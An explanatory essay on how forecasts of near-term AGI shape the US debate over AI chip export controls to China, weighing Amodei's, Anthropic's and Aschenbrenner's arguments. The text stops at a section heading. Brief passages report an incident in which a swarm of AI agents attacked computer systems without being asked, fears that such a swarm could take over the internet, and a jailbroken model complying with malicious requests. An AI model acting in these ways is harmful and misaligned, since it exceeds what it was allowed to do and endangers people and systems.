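# Short AI timelines in the dispute over AI chip export controls

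## Chips, export controls and AI timelines: the background

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. This is an export control, a rule that bars companies from sending certain goods, tools or know-how abroad without permission. Two administrations have since tightened, loosened and rewritten it, and the dispute over it now depends partly on how soon people expect AI to be able to do nearly all human intellectual work. People who expect this within a few years have "short timelines", and some of them conclude that America must deny China chips at once. Chip sellers and their allies in government also want to act quickly, but their aim is to get American hardware into as many countries as possible before a rival's hardware arrives.

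### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most AI chips today descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which the Californian company Nvidia introduced for video games in 1999 (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. The chip does two jobs with these weights, which place heavy demands on different parts of the chip.

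Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. The work is too much for one chip, so the developer splits it among thousands, which must keep exchanging results. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Barath Harithas says that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 GPUs and that the cluster the company xAI built in Memphis has about 100,000. Processing speed is usually the main limit on training, followed by the speed of the links between chips.

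Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, differs from training because its speed usually depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. The model writes its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each fragment. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each. Nvidia's H200 can move about 4.8 trillion bytes a second out of memory, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second. The calculations for those 48 fragments use around half a percent of the chip's processing power, so operators use the idle capacity to answer many users at once. Because of this difference, Nvidia has been able to sell a chip in China that is poor at training but good at inference.

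American firms, chiefly Nvidia and to a lesser extent AMD, design the best of these chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them for both. TSMC in turn depends on a handful of toolmakers. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, says three American companies, one Japanese company and the Dutch firm ASML make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and each machine costs more than $100 million. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure.

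Software also limits the choice of chip supplier. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips using a system called CUDA, and a customer who leaves Nvidia has to re-solve many hard problems that CUDA solves for free. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 controls, cites an estimate that Nvidia then accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China.

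### How a licence requirement works

The legal basis for the export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items. An exporter looks up the item and the destination, and applies to BIS for a licence if the combination requires one.

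The outcome of a licence application depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from the position that it will refuse the application. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) quotes lawyers who describe such a review as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application against set conditions. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.

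American law also applies to chips that no American company designed or made. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods that a foreign factory produces with American technology, which every advanced chip factory uses. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC. According to McGuire, the Biden administration then applied the rule to a whole country for certain types of chip.

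### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS announced the first round of controls on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and had a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The link threshold was meant to exempt game-console processors while covering those connected together in data centres. The rules also restricted chip-design software, chipmaking tools and the components of those tools, since a ban on finished chips alone would have given Chinese designers a protected home market. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both thresholds, but Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by bringing a chip below just one of them. It built the A800 and H800 for China with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and the Chinese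 company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

A year later, in October 2023, BIS closed that gap. It began to assess chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and by "performance density", which relates that figure to the chip's size. Slowing the link no longer kept a chip outside the controls, so the A800 and H800 became subject to them. BIS also extended licence requirements for certain uses to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia responded in November 2023 with the H20, a cut-down H100 with far less processing power but fast memory. The H20 was weak by BIS's measure but rather good for running models, and McGuire has since called its omission from the controls an oversight.

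The later disputes concern four chips at different levels of performance. The speeds below come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. They are in trillions of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the shortest format all four chips can handle.

| Chip | Generation | Speed | Multiple of H20 | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
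| H20 | Hopper, for China, 2023 | 296 | 1 | Weak processing, fast memory |
| H100 | Hopper, 2022 | 1,979 | 6.7 | The chip from which Nvidia derived the H20 |
| H200 | Hopper, 2024 | 1,979 | 6.7 | 40 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Blackwell, 2025 | about 4,500 | about 15 | Can also calculate with 4-bit numbers |

The ranking of the chips is clear enough, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the measure. Nvidia has advertised Blackwell as thirty times better than the H200 at inference. IFP objects that this figure compares 4-bit work on Blackwell with 8-bit work on the H200, assumes the kind of task and network that suit Blackwell best, and leaves out Blackwell's higher price. Per dollar, IFP finds the two close to equal for many inference tasks, with Blackwell up to five times better on the tasks it suits. A training cluster of H200s would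 cost about 50 percent more than an equally powerful one of Blackwells. IFP was arguing against selling the H200 to China and had reason to stress how good it is. Still, per-chip comparisons don't show that a buyer who can afford more chips can make up for weaker ones.

### Why Washington acted in 2022

Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, traces the October 2022 controls to a belief about how AI advances. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he writes that officials had been following "scaling laws", the observed pattern that AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power, or compute. If the pattern held, whoever lacked advanced chips would fall behind in AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes Miller as saying that "the real cause"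 of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive AI progress.

McGuire's first-hand account supports this, though he recalls that officials differed in their confidence. Some colleagues were completely convinced that the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility but not guaranteed. They agreed on the policy anyway because they judged its return "very positive, no matter what". McGuire is defending his own work with four years of hindsight, so his memory of the reasoning may not be fully reliable. But the controls came a month before ChatGPT, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Washington was reacting to the public excitement.

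The export controls also had an older military rationale. CSIS noted in 2022 that Washington had barred Intel from selling high-end processors to a Chinese military university in 2015, but that the university kept building supercomputers with them by buying through shell companies. If officials could not tell military buyers from civilian ones, their remaining option was to refuse both. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also records that in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set the goal of "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.

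None of these reasons includes a date. A scaling law relates a model's quality to the compute used to train it. Predicting the year in which AI will match human ability also requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow and a judgement about what level of quality amounts to human ability. McGuire and his colleagues did expect rapid, exponential progress, but by his account the case for acting in 2022 did not depend on when AI would reach any particular level.

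### What a timeline claim is

Readers can check a claim about AI timelines only if it includes a threshold that AI will cross, a date by which AI will cross it, and a degree of confidence.

Among the usual thresholds in AI timelines, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly human-level ability in all areas, and superintelligence means ability far beyond that. Forecasters disagree about whether getting from one to the other would take months or decades.

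Two descriptions of the mood around 2022 differ in the level of AI expected, the date and the confidence stated. Brookings reports that after ChatGPT appeared, superintelligence, defined as AI that substantially surpasses people in all cognitive tasks, seemed "within reach in just a few years". McGuire says that he and his colleagues foresaw models able to think as well as humans, at first perhaps only in niche tasks, and that it "might not be that long" before AI was extremely good. The Brookings threshold is far above human level in every task, while McGuire's could be human level in only some, so a year of rapid progress could prove McGuire right without producing superintelligence. Brookings gives a loose date, a few years from late 2022, and McGuire gives none. McGuire does say how sure he was that the scaling laws would hold, whereas Brookings attaches no probability to the view, which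 it reports in order to dispute.

Speakers omit their confidence more often than any other part of a forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2035 can truthfully tell one audience that it could arrive by 2027 and another that it probably will not arrive this decade. Both statements come from the same forecast, but policies based on them would look quite different.

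### Three claims that travel together

Arguments about chips often run the following statements into one:

- AI matters for national power.
- AI will matter decisively soon.
- Chips decide who leads in AI.

Only the claim that AI will soon matter decisively is about timelines. The importance of AI for national power is common ground. CSIS noted in 2022 that leaders in both Washington and Beijing, including Xi Jinping, believed in it. The claim about the role of chips concerns causes. A June 2026 text from the Hudson Institute, a think tank whose contributors include supporters of controls, makes this claim directly, describing compute as likely "the decisive factor" in the contest.

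It is possible to accept some of these and reject others. Harithas holds that the controls are really about AI and the pursuit of AGI, and that compute should be the main unit of measurement, but the same paper calls the timeline for advanced AI "uncertain and indeterminate". He says experts expect a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, but that is a forecast about hardware and doesn't depend on whether such a model reaches human level. One could also expect AGI very soon and doubt that chips determine who develops it. Miller found in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models, though they might hamper Chinese firms in running those models at scale. Such evidence bears on how much chips matter but not on when AGI will arrive.

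### The parties, and two meanings of "diffusion"

Supporters of controls want to deny or further restrict China's access to advanced chips. They include Sullivan and McGuire, researchers at IFP, members of Congress from both parties, and some companies that build the leading models. Their opponents often call them hawks.

Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, are on the other side. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). (Nvidia reinstated Huang the same month he left.) Officials in the second Trump administration have made a related case for exporting the whole "American AI stack", meaning chips, the software that runs on them, cloud services and models, as one package. The administration as a whole doesn't fit neatly into either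 camp, since it has refused China the Blackwell chips but licensed weaker ones.

People who want American AI technology sold as widely as possible are called diffusion advocates. Despite its name, the Biden administration's "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" of January 2025, known as the diffusion rule, restricted the spread of AI technology by limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Diffusion advocates opposed the rule, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

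## The argument that near-term AGI makes denying China chips urgent

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two pieces arguing that America should tighten its chip controls. He wrote the first, a Wall Street Journal op-ed titled *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, with Matt Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) expected AI to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and to complete tasks that take people months or years, such as designing new weapons. They asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses contained in a data center".

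Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in steps before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's model of the same kind, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, and to some people the controls looked like a failure. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that R1 made the controls more important than before. His argument has six premises:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
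2. Building it will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.
3. Several American companies will have those chips.
4. China will have them only if export controls fail.
5. A temporary lead may become a durable one, because AI can help build better AI.
6. A world in which both America and China have such AI is worse than one in which only America and its allies have it.

Amodei concluded that well-enforced controls were the most important factor in whether the world would become "bipolar", with both countries having this AI, or "unipolar". He therefore wanted Washington to close the remaining gaps quickly and ban the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time.

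He is much more confident in some premises than in others. He says American companies will "definitely" have the chips, calls the date "most likely", and claims only "at least the possibility" of a durable lead. That last premise matters more than its cautious wording suggests.

### What the date does in the argument

| Premise | Does it depend on the date? | Effect of a slip to 2031-2032 |
|---|---|---|
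| AI surpasses almost all humans in 2026-2027 | Yes | False |
| This takes millions of chips | Partly | Better methods may have cut the number |
| American companies will have them | Hardly | Still true |
| China gets them only if controls fail | Yes | Weaker every year as Chinese chipmaking improves |
| A temporary lead may become durable | No | Unchanged |
| Two such powers are worse than one democratic bloc | No | Unchanged |

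If the date slipped by five years and Amodei's other premises stayed the same, his conclusion that controls decide between the two worlds would still follow, since none of those premises includes a date. But it would no longer follow that Washington has to act at once. A chip that China buys in 2025 can help train the decisive model of 2027, but by 2032 it would be seven years old and several generations behind. A government that mishandled its licences for a year or two would have time to correct the mistake.

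Holding the other premises fixed favors the argument, though, because the premise about China's chip supply will hold only for a limited time. Soon after the essay, the host of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, asked Amodei in an interview about Nvidia's warning that a ban would send customers to Huawei. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up on chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that timescale "almost irrelevant". He said the period that mattered was 2026 and 2027, "or at the latest, 2030".

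Counting from early 2025, his 10 to 15 years end between 2035 and 2040. If the decisive AI came in 2032, China would still be behind on chips, but it would have had seven years to work on them instead of two. If it came in 2037, China might already have caught up, in which case the controls would no longer affect the outcome. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which defends the controls, also grants that Chinese chips will inevitably improve and that controls can only influence the pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up on chips in about ten years and stay only one or two years behind on models until then.

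The drawbacks of the controls also matter more on a slower timeline, as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Controls give China a reason to develop its own high-end chips, and they push companies to rearrange their supply chains beyond the reach of future controls. Anyone who expects the decisive moment in two years can ignore both effects, but if AI takes a decade or more to change national power, they have time to take hold before it does.

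A later date for AGI would also change which controls matter most. If AGI were five years further off, a supporter of controls should worry less about this year's shipment of chips and more about chipmaking equipment, because chips age and the equipment keeps producing new ones. Amodei noted in the interview that a country with enough chips can make "model after model", and that this is even truer of chipmaking equipment.

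### How many chips it takes

DeepSeek's success with modest hardware seemed to undercut the premise about millions of chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because they forced its engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

Amodei answered that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling, he guessed about fourfold a year, as engineers found better methods. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, roughly a year after American companies developed the models it approached, and he estimated that those companies could have reached V3's quality for half the money. A training bill one-eighth the size of theirs would therefore have been on trend. He argued that companies respond to such savings by spending the same money or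 more on a smarter model, not by buying fewer chips. DeepSeek itself reportedly had about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, perhaps a half or a third as many as a major American developer had. He thought that controls could not stop purchases of that size but could stop China from getting a million chips, since it is easy to hide a billion dollars of trade but not a hundred billion.

This is a good answer to the claim that efficiency makes chips unimportant. But the fourfold rate causes trouble for Amodei's own argument, which is about reaching a particular threshold. Say that AI smarter than almost all humans takes two million chips in 2027. At his rate it would take 500,000 in 2028 and 125,000 in 2029. A country with fewer chips still gets there, only later. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese chips, then

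delay in years = log R / log 4

A fourfold gap in chips delays China by one year, and a sixteenfold gap by two. With 50,000 chips against two million, the delay is about two years and eight months. The formula assumes that Chinese companies find or copy new methods as fast as American ones, which may overstate their ability. It also assumes that China's stock of chips stays constant. If the stock grows, the delay shrinks. These numbers are rough, but on Amodei's own estimate of progress, the controls postpone the bipolar world by a few years rather than prevent it. The value of the delay depends on what the leader can do with it.

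### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic put a number on the lead it wanted. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two ways in which the competition with China might stand in that year, by which time the company expects "transformative AI" to have arrived. (In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) had said that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027.)

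In the good scenario, Washington has tightened the controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a leap in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and democracies have time to write the rules for it.

In the bad scenario, Washington has loosened its chip controls or left the gaps in them open, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing deploys these slightly weaker models in the economy and the armed forces faster than America deploys its own. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. China can spare older chips for these data centres because its home market also runs on American chips, which Chinese companies buy under licence, smuggle in or rent abroad. If that reasoning is right, selling Nvidia's chips to China helps Huawei win customers elsewhere,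 which is the reverse of what diffusion advocates expect.

Anthropic says that the window for securing the good scenario is closing, and that people may look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity". The supply of compute is growing quickly and AI is doing more of the work of building AI, so a late policy would take effect after much of the progress had been made. Anthropic's main example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it. In ChinAI, Ding sees some validity in this argument, since China regulates how companies report vulnerabilities,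 but finds the rules ambiguous and doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

The hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months is at least consistent with Amodei's estimate of progress. Anthropic cites a study that found America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stronger restrictions. By the formula above, that gap translates to a lead of about 21 months.

The company has three policy requests:

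- Close the gaps in the controls, meaning smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and the loopholes for chipmaking equipment.
- Restrict Chinese access to American models and punish distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Promote the export of American AI hardware and models to the rest of the world.

Diffusion advocates would endorse the last of these, and Anthropic praises the Trump administration for pursuing it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to sell to China, but they also give different reasons for selling to everyone else. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei criticises people who treat AI as a matter of trade policy, with the aim of spreading American technology. He wants democracies to share chips freely within a coalition and deny them to adversaries, so that access gives countries a reason to join. He values market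 share mostly because it keeps Chinese suppliers out.

The request about distillation implicitly amends the argument Amodei made in January 2025. He then called controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips, and he took no position on whether DeepSeek had copied American models. By 2026 Anthropic was saying that Chinese labs stayed close both by evading the chip controls and by distilling American models. If a lab can stay within months of the frontier partly by copying, even perfect chip controls would not be enough to produce a unipolar world. Anthropic replies that distillation also takes chips, so tighter controls would hamper it as well. In Senate testimony for the company in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) made a more modest claim that is easier to defend, that chips and the tools to make them are the most significant factor America can control.

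### Whether a short lead can last

A lead of a year or two would be decisive if the leader could use it to get further ahead. Anthropic explains how this might work. A company with more compute can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms. These produce better models, which then do part of the research on their successors. In January 2025 Amodei presented this loop as a possibility, but by May 2026 his company wrote that a compute advantage "compounds" into a durable lead.

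The first half of this argument is no longer speculative. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned in June that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years.

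But a loop that speeds up progress does not necessarily lengthen a lead. If two companies each improve their models fourfold a year and one is six months behind, the leader's models are twice as good as the follower's by that measure. If AI systems doing research then raise the pace to sixteenfold a year at both companies, the leader's models become four times as good, but the follower is still six months behind. For the lead to grow in months, the follower's loop has to run more slowly, and the main reason it would is a shortage of compute. So the premise about a durable lead holds only if the compute gap persists while the loop is running and the follower cannot steal or copy what the leader finds.

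The same example shows why a constant lag could become more dangerous. If what matters is how much stronger one side is on a given day, a six-month lag may be tolerable at today's pace of AI progress but not at a faster one. Amodei likens a fight between a country with powerful AI and a rival three years behind to one between World War II Marines and medieval swordsmen. But three years is longer than the lead Anthropic hopes for, and far longer than the current lead, which most estimates put at several months.

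Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances are left out. Ding's historical research gives reason to ask this. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to change the military, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China as trailing by several months or more on models but concentrating on putting AI into factories, hospitals and government services. If putting AI to use matters as much as the quality of the models, a lead of a few months may be worth little.

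Anthropic accepts part of this, since in its bad scenario China wins by adopting AI faster. It disagrees about military uses, saying that a government can field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Ding points out in ChinAI that Anthropic's source for this discusses development cycles in the war in Ukraine, and that there is much evidence of hype about AI in drones. He also cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work. He expects whole armies to find adjusting to AI much harder.

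The history is persuasive for anything that requires an organisation to change how it works, but less so for cyberattacks. A state with a model like Mythos Preview can start looking for vulnerabilities in its rival's software without retraining its army, and a lead of months could let it do real damage. That advantage still falls well short of the commanding position in everything that the January 2025 essay warned of.

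Amodei's best-known comparison assumes the decisive version of the argument. At Davos in January 2026, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, he called the sales "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Unlike a nuclear weapon, a single H200 isn't dangerous by itself, and by Amodei's own account the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. The danger he describes depends on how many chips China gets in total before the threshold. The comparison might fit the sale of a million chips in 2026 if powerful AI is a year or two away, but it fits a small licensed batch poorly, and if timelines are long it fits neither sale.

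### A lead as time for caution

Amodei also has a safety argument for the controls. He gave it to ChinaTalk when the host reminded him that safety advocates, himself included, had warned about racing for years. If America and China are level at every stage, he said, neither can risk slowing down, and anyone who proposes a safety law is told that China will jump ahead, an objection he thought was correct. But if America were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be in front.

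A country can get such a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up uses the time that caution needs, while export controls widen the gap without using any of it. This is Amodei's answer to the charge that he is feeding a race. He added that American companies can restrain one another because a single law can bind them all, whereas no authority stands above America and China. He acknowledged that the approach might be futile and that the trade-offs were real.

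Anthropic adds evidence that it matters who leads. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures support the view that the Chinese labs took fewer precautions, but they don't show that a large American lead would make the world safer. Ding, writing in ChinAI, doubts that it would, and cites theoretical work by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors to an AI race increases the danger in some conditions and reduces it in others.

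The amount of time is also a problem. In Amodei's example, America uses a quarter of its lead for safety. A quarter of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is three to six months, and a quarter of today's lead is a matter of weeks. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wants to slow the whole industry and thinks that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. A delay that long would use up nearly all of the lead Anthropic hopes for. This may be why his plan has a third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, after outside evaluators inside each company and common limits among companies in democracies. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

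The safety argument is also in tension with the premise of a durable lead, which relies on America being the first to let AI build better AI. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that this process could outrun people's ability to control it, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A country that follows his advice gives up some of the compounding progress that was supposed to make its lead last. Controls slow the same process in China, which reduces the tension but doesn't remove it.

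The leading country also doesn't have to use its lead for caution. On September 8, 2026, with American models ahead, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Amodei could reply that the lead is still too short to change views like Bessent's, but he has not said how long it would have to be before an American government felt safe enough to slow down.

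### Power in one country's hands

A reader who accepts the argument's claims about chips and timelines may still not want a unipolar world. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that America will still control AI if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength.

Amodei shares more of this worry than his critics tend to acknowledge. In a footnote to the January 2025 essay, he writes that the aim is to keep authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should have the benefits of AI in science and medicine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. He doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI. His remedies include a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, limits on the government's bulk purchases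 of personal data, and a coalition of sovereign states that other countries could join if they met its standards.

These checks are sensible, but they are still proposals, while the chip controls already exist. If powerful AI is as close as Amodei believes, the controls are more urgent, but America is also more likely to gain its commanding lead before the safeguards are in place.

It is also uncertain how bad the bipolar world would be. Amodei fears it because he thinks China, even with AI no better than America's, could direct more talent and money to military uses and use its industrial base to pull ahead. Ding answers in ChinAI that China has been slow to spread new technology beyond its leading companies. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that its armed forces trail America's in using civilian technology. If he is right, America would still have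 an advantage in using AI even if China's models were equally good. He also rejects the choice between two scenarios as false, arguing that near-parity need not entrench repression around the world.

### Whether the argument provokes the race it fears

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which arms itself in response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring this, and of making an arms race more likely by stressing hostility towards China rather than cooperation.

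The Chinese response to his September 2026 essay fits the pattern. China's commerce ministry treated the essay as Cold War thinking. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation on slowing AI while using chip restrictions to widen America's lead over the "next 3-5 years". People's Daily Online is state media, and Beijing would like the controls gone whatever their effect on safety. Still, Xiang's complaint is fair, because a government that believes America will use a slowdown to get further ahead has little reason to join it.

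Amodei replies that the race doesn't depend on him. He told ChinaTalk that two rival states will compete "by default" over a technology this valuable, and that talks might make things ten percent safer, which would be worth having. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls. It also argues that China will negotiate more seriously with a country that is well ahead.

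The record before 2022 shows that American controls did not start China's drive for its own chips, but they may still have changed it. Nobody has yet been able to test the prediction that a large lead would get China to negotiate. An agreement to slow AI would also need some way to check that each side was complying, possibly a mechanism built into the chips. Ding argues that tighter controls would undermine cooperation on this, though he allows that they might still be justified.

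In early 2025 Amodei thought that only compelling evidence of danger to every country could change the two governments' calculations, and that no such evidence existed. By September 2026 he was citing an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

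## Insider essays forecasting AGI by 2027 and their use by supporters of controls

In June 2024, seven months before Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner linked a forecast of AGI by 2027 to competition with China in his 165-page *Situational Awareness*. The scenario *AI 2027* and the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* took up the same theme in the spring of 2025. All three treat advanced AI as a matter of national security and chips as one of its main ingredients. Those premises favor export controls, but the documents' other positions fit awkwardly with the case for them. Aschenbrenner thinks controls matter less than guarding secrets, *AI 2027* depicts a race with China that ends in disaster, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against trying to get far ahead of China.

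### Counting orders of magnitude

In his opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He bases this forecast on counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Aschenbrenner compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and its GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. Between the two models, the compute used for training grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, and better algorithms had the same effect as a further 10- to 100-fold increase. He multiplies the two factors to get "effective compute", and asks whether it will make a second jump of the same size in the four years after GPT-4. Over the long run, compute and algorithms have each improved a little more than threefold a year (about half an order of magnitude), so effective compute has grown about tenfold a year.

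Four years at that rate gives a factor of 10,000, but Aschenbrenner predicts about 100,000. To reach his figure, either compute or algorithms must be near the top of his range. For compute, that means a cluster costing more than $100 billion by the end of 2027. He considers this plausible, and a cluster costing tens of billions very likely. He also expects gains from "unhobbling" (giving models tools, time to reason and the ability to act on their own), but he doesn't quantify them.

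The weak step in Aschenbrenner's argument is the last one, from effective compute to ability. He bases it on a comparison to schoolchildren, which he admits is highly imperfect. He also admits that developers were running out of internet text to train on, but trusts them to find a way round it. Even so, Dubach reviews his dated predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and finds those on computing and energy more convincing than those on what governments would do.

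### Why controls come second in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, warns against complacency about the chip controls. He thought China could still compete if it built more than America and stole American algorithms.

Aschenbrenner argued that SMIC could already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. He put the cost of a Huawei chip made this way at two to three times that of an Nvidia chip with the same performance. But manufacturing, even with memory and packaging, accounts for less than a fifth of what Nvidia charges, and chips are only 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre, so he thought China could absorb a good deal of inefficiency. He expected electricity to be the scarcer input for the largest clusters, one of which might need 100 gigawatts, and over the previous decade China had added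 roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. He left open how many 7-nanometre chips China could produce, and if the number is small, controls do much more than he allows.

He was more worried about theft. In *Lock Down the Labs* he guesses that the controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold, while American algorithmic secrets, if companies could keep them, would be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year in both countries, as his trend implies, a tenfold advantage amounts to a one-year lead.

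| Advantage | Factor | Worth in time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | about 3 | about 6 months |
| Algorithmic secrets, if kept | 10 to 100 | 1 to 2 years |
| The lead Aschenbrenner wants | 100 | 2 years |

By this estimate, the controls provide about a quarter of the lead he wants, assuming Chinese labs don't offset higher chip prices by spending more.

 

Aschenbrenner called the chip export controls "prescient" but considered security a higher priority. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet, intensive vetting of staff, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He also wanted the clusters built in America, "not in dictatorships that offer easy money", so he disagrees with diffusion advocates who would sell large clusters to friendly autocracies.

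Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for securing AI labs depends heavily on his forecast date for AGI. Protecting a model's weights from a hostile state takes years of preparation, so a country that expects AGI in three or four years has to start at once. He expected the key algorithmic breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Locking down the labs also leaves a gap that became more obvious later, because they still sell access to their models, and a rival can distil a model from its answers without stealing anything.

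### China's 12 percent in *AI 2027*

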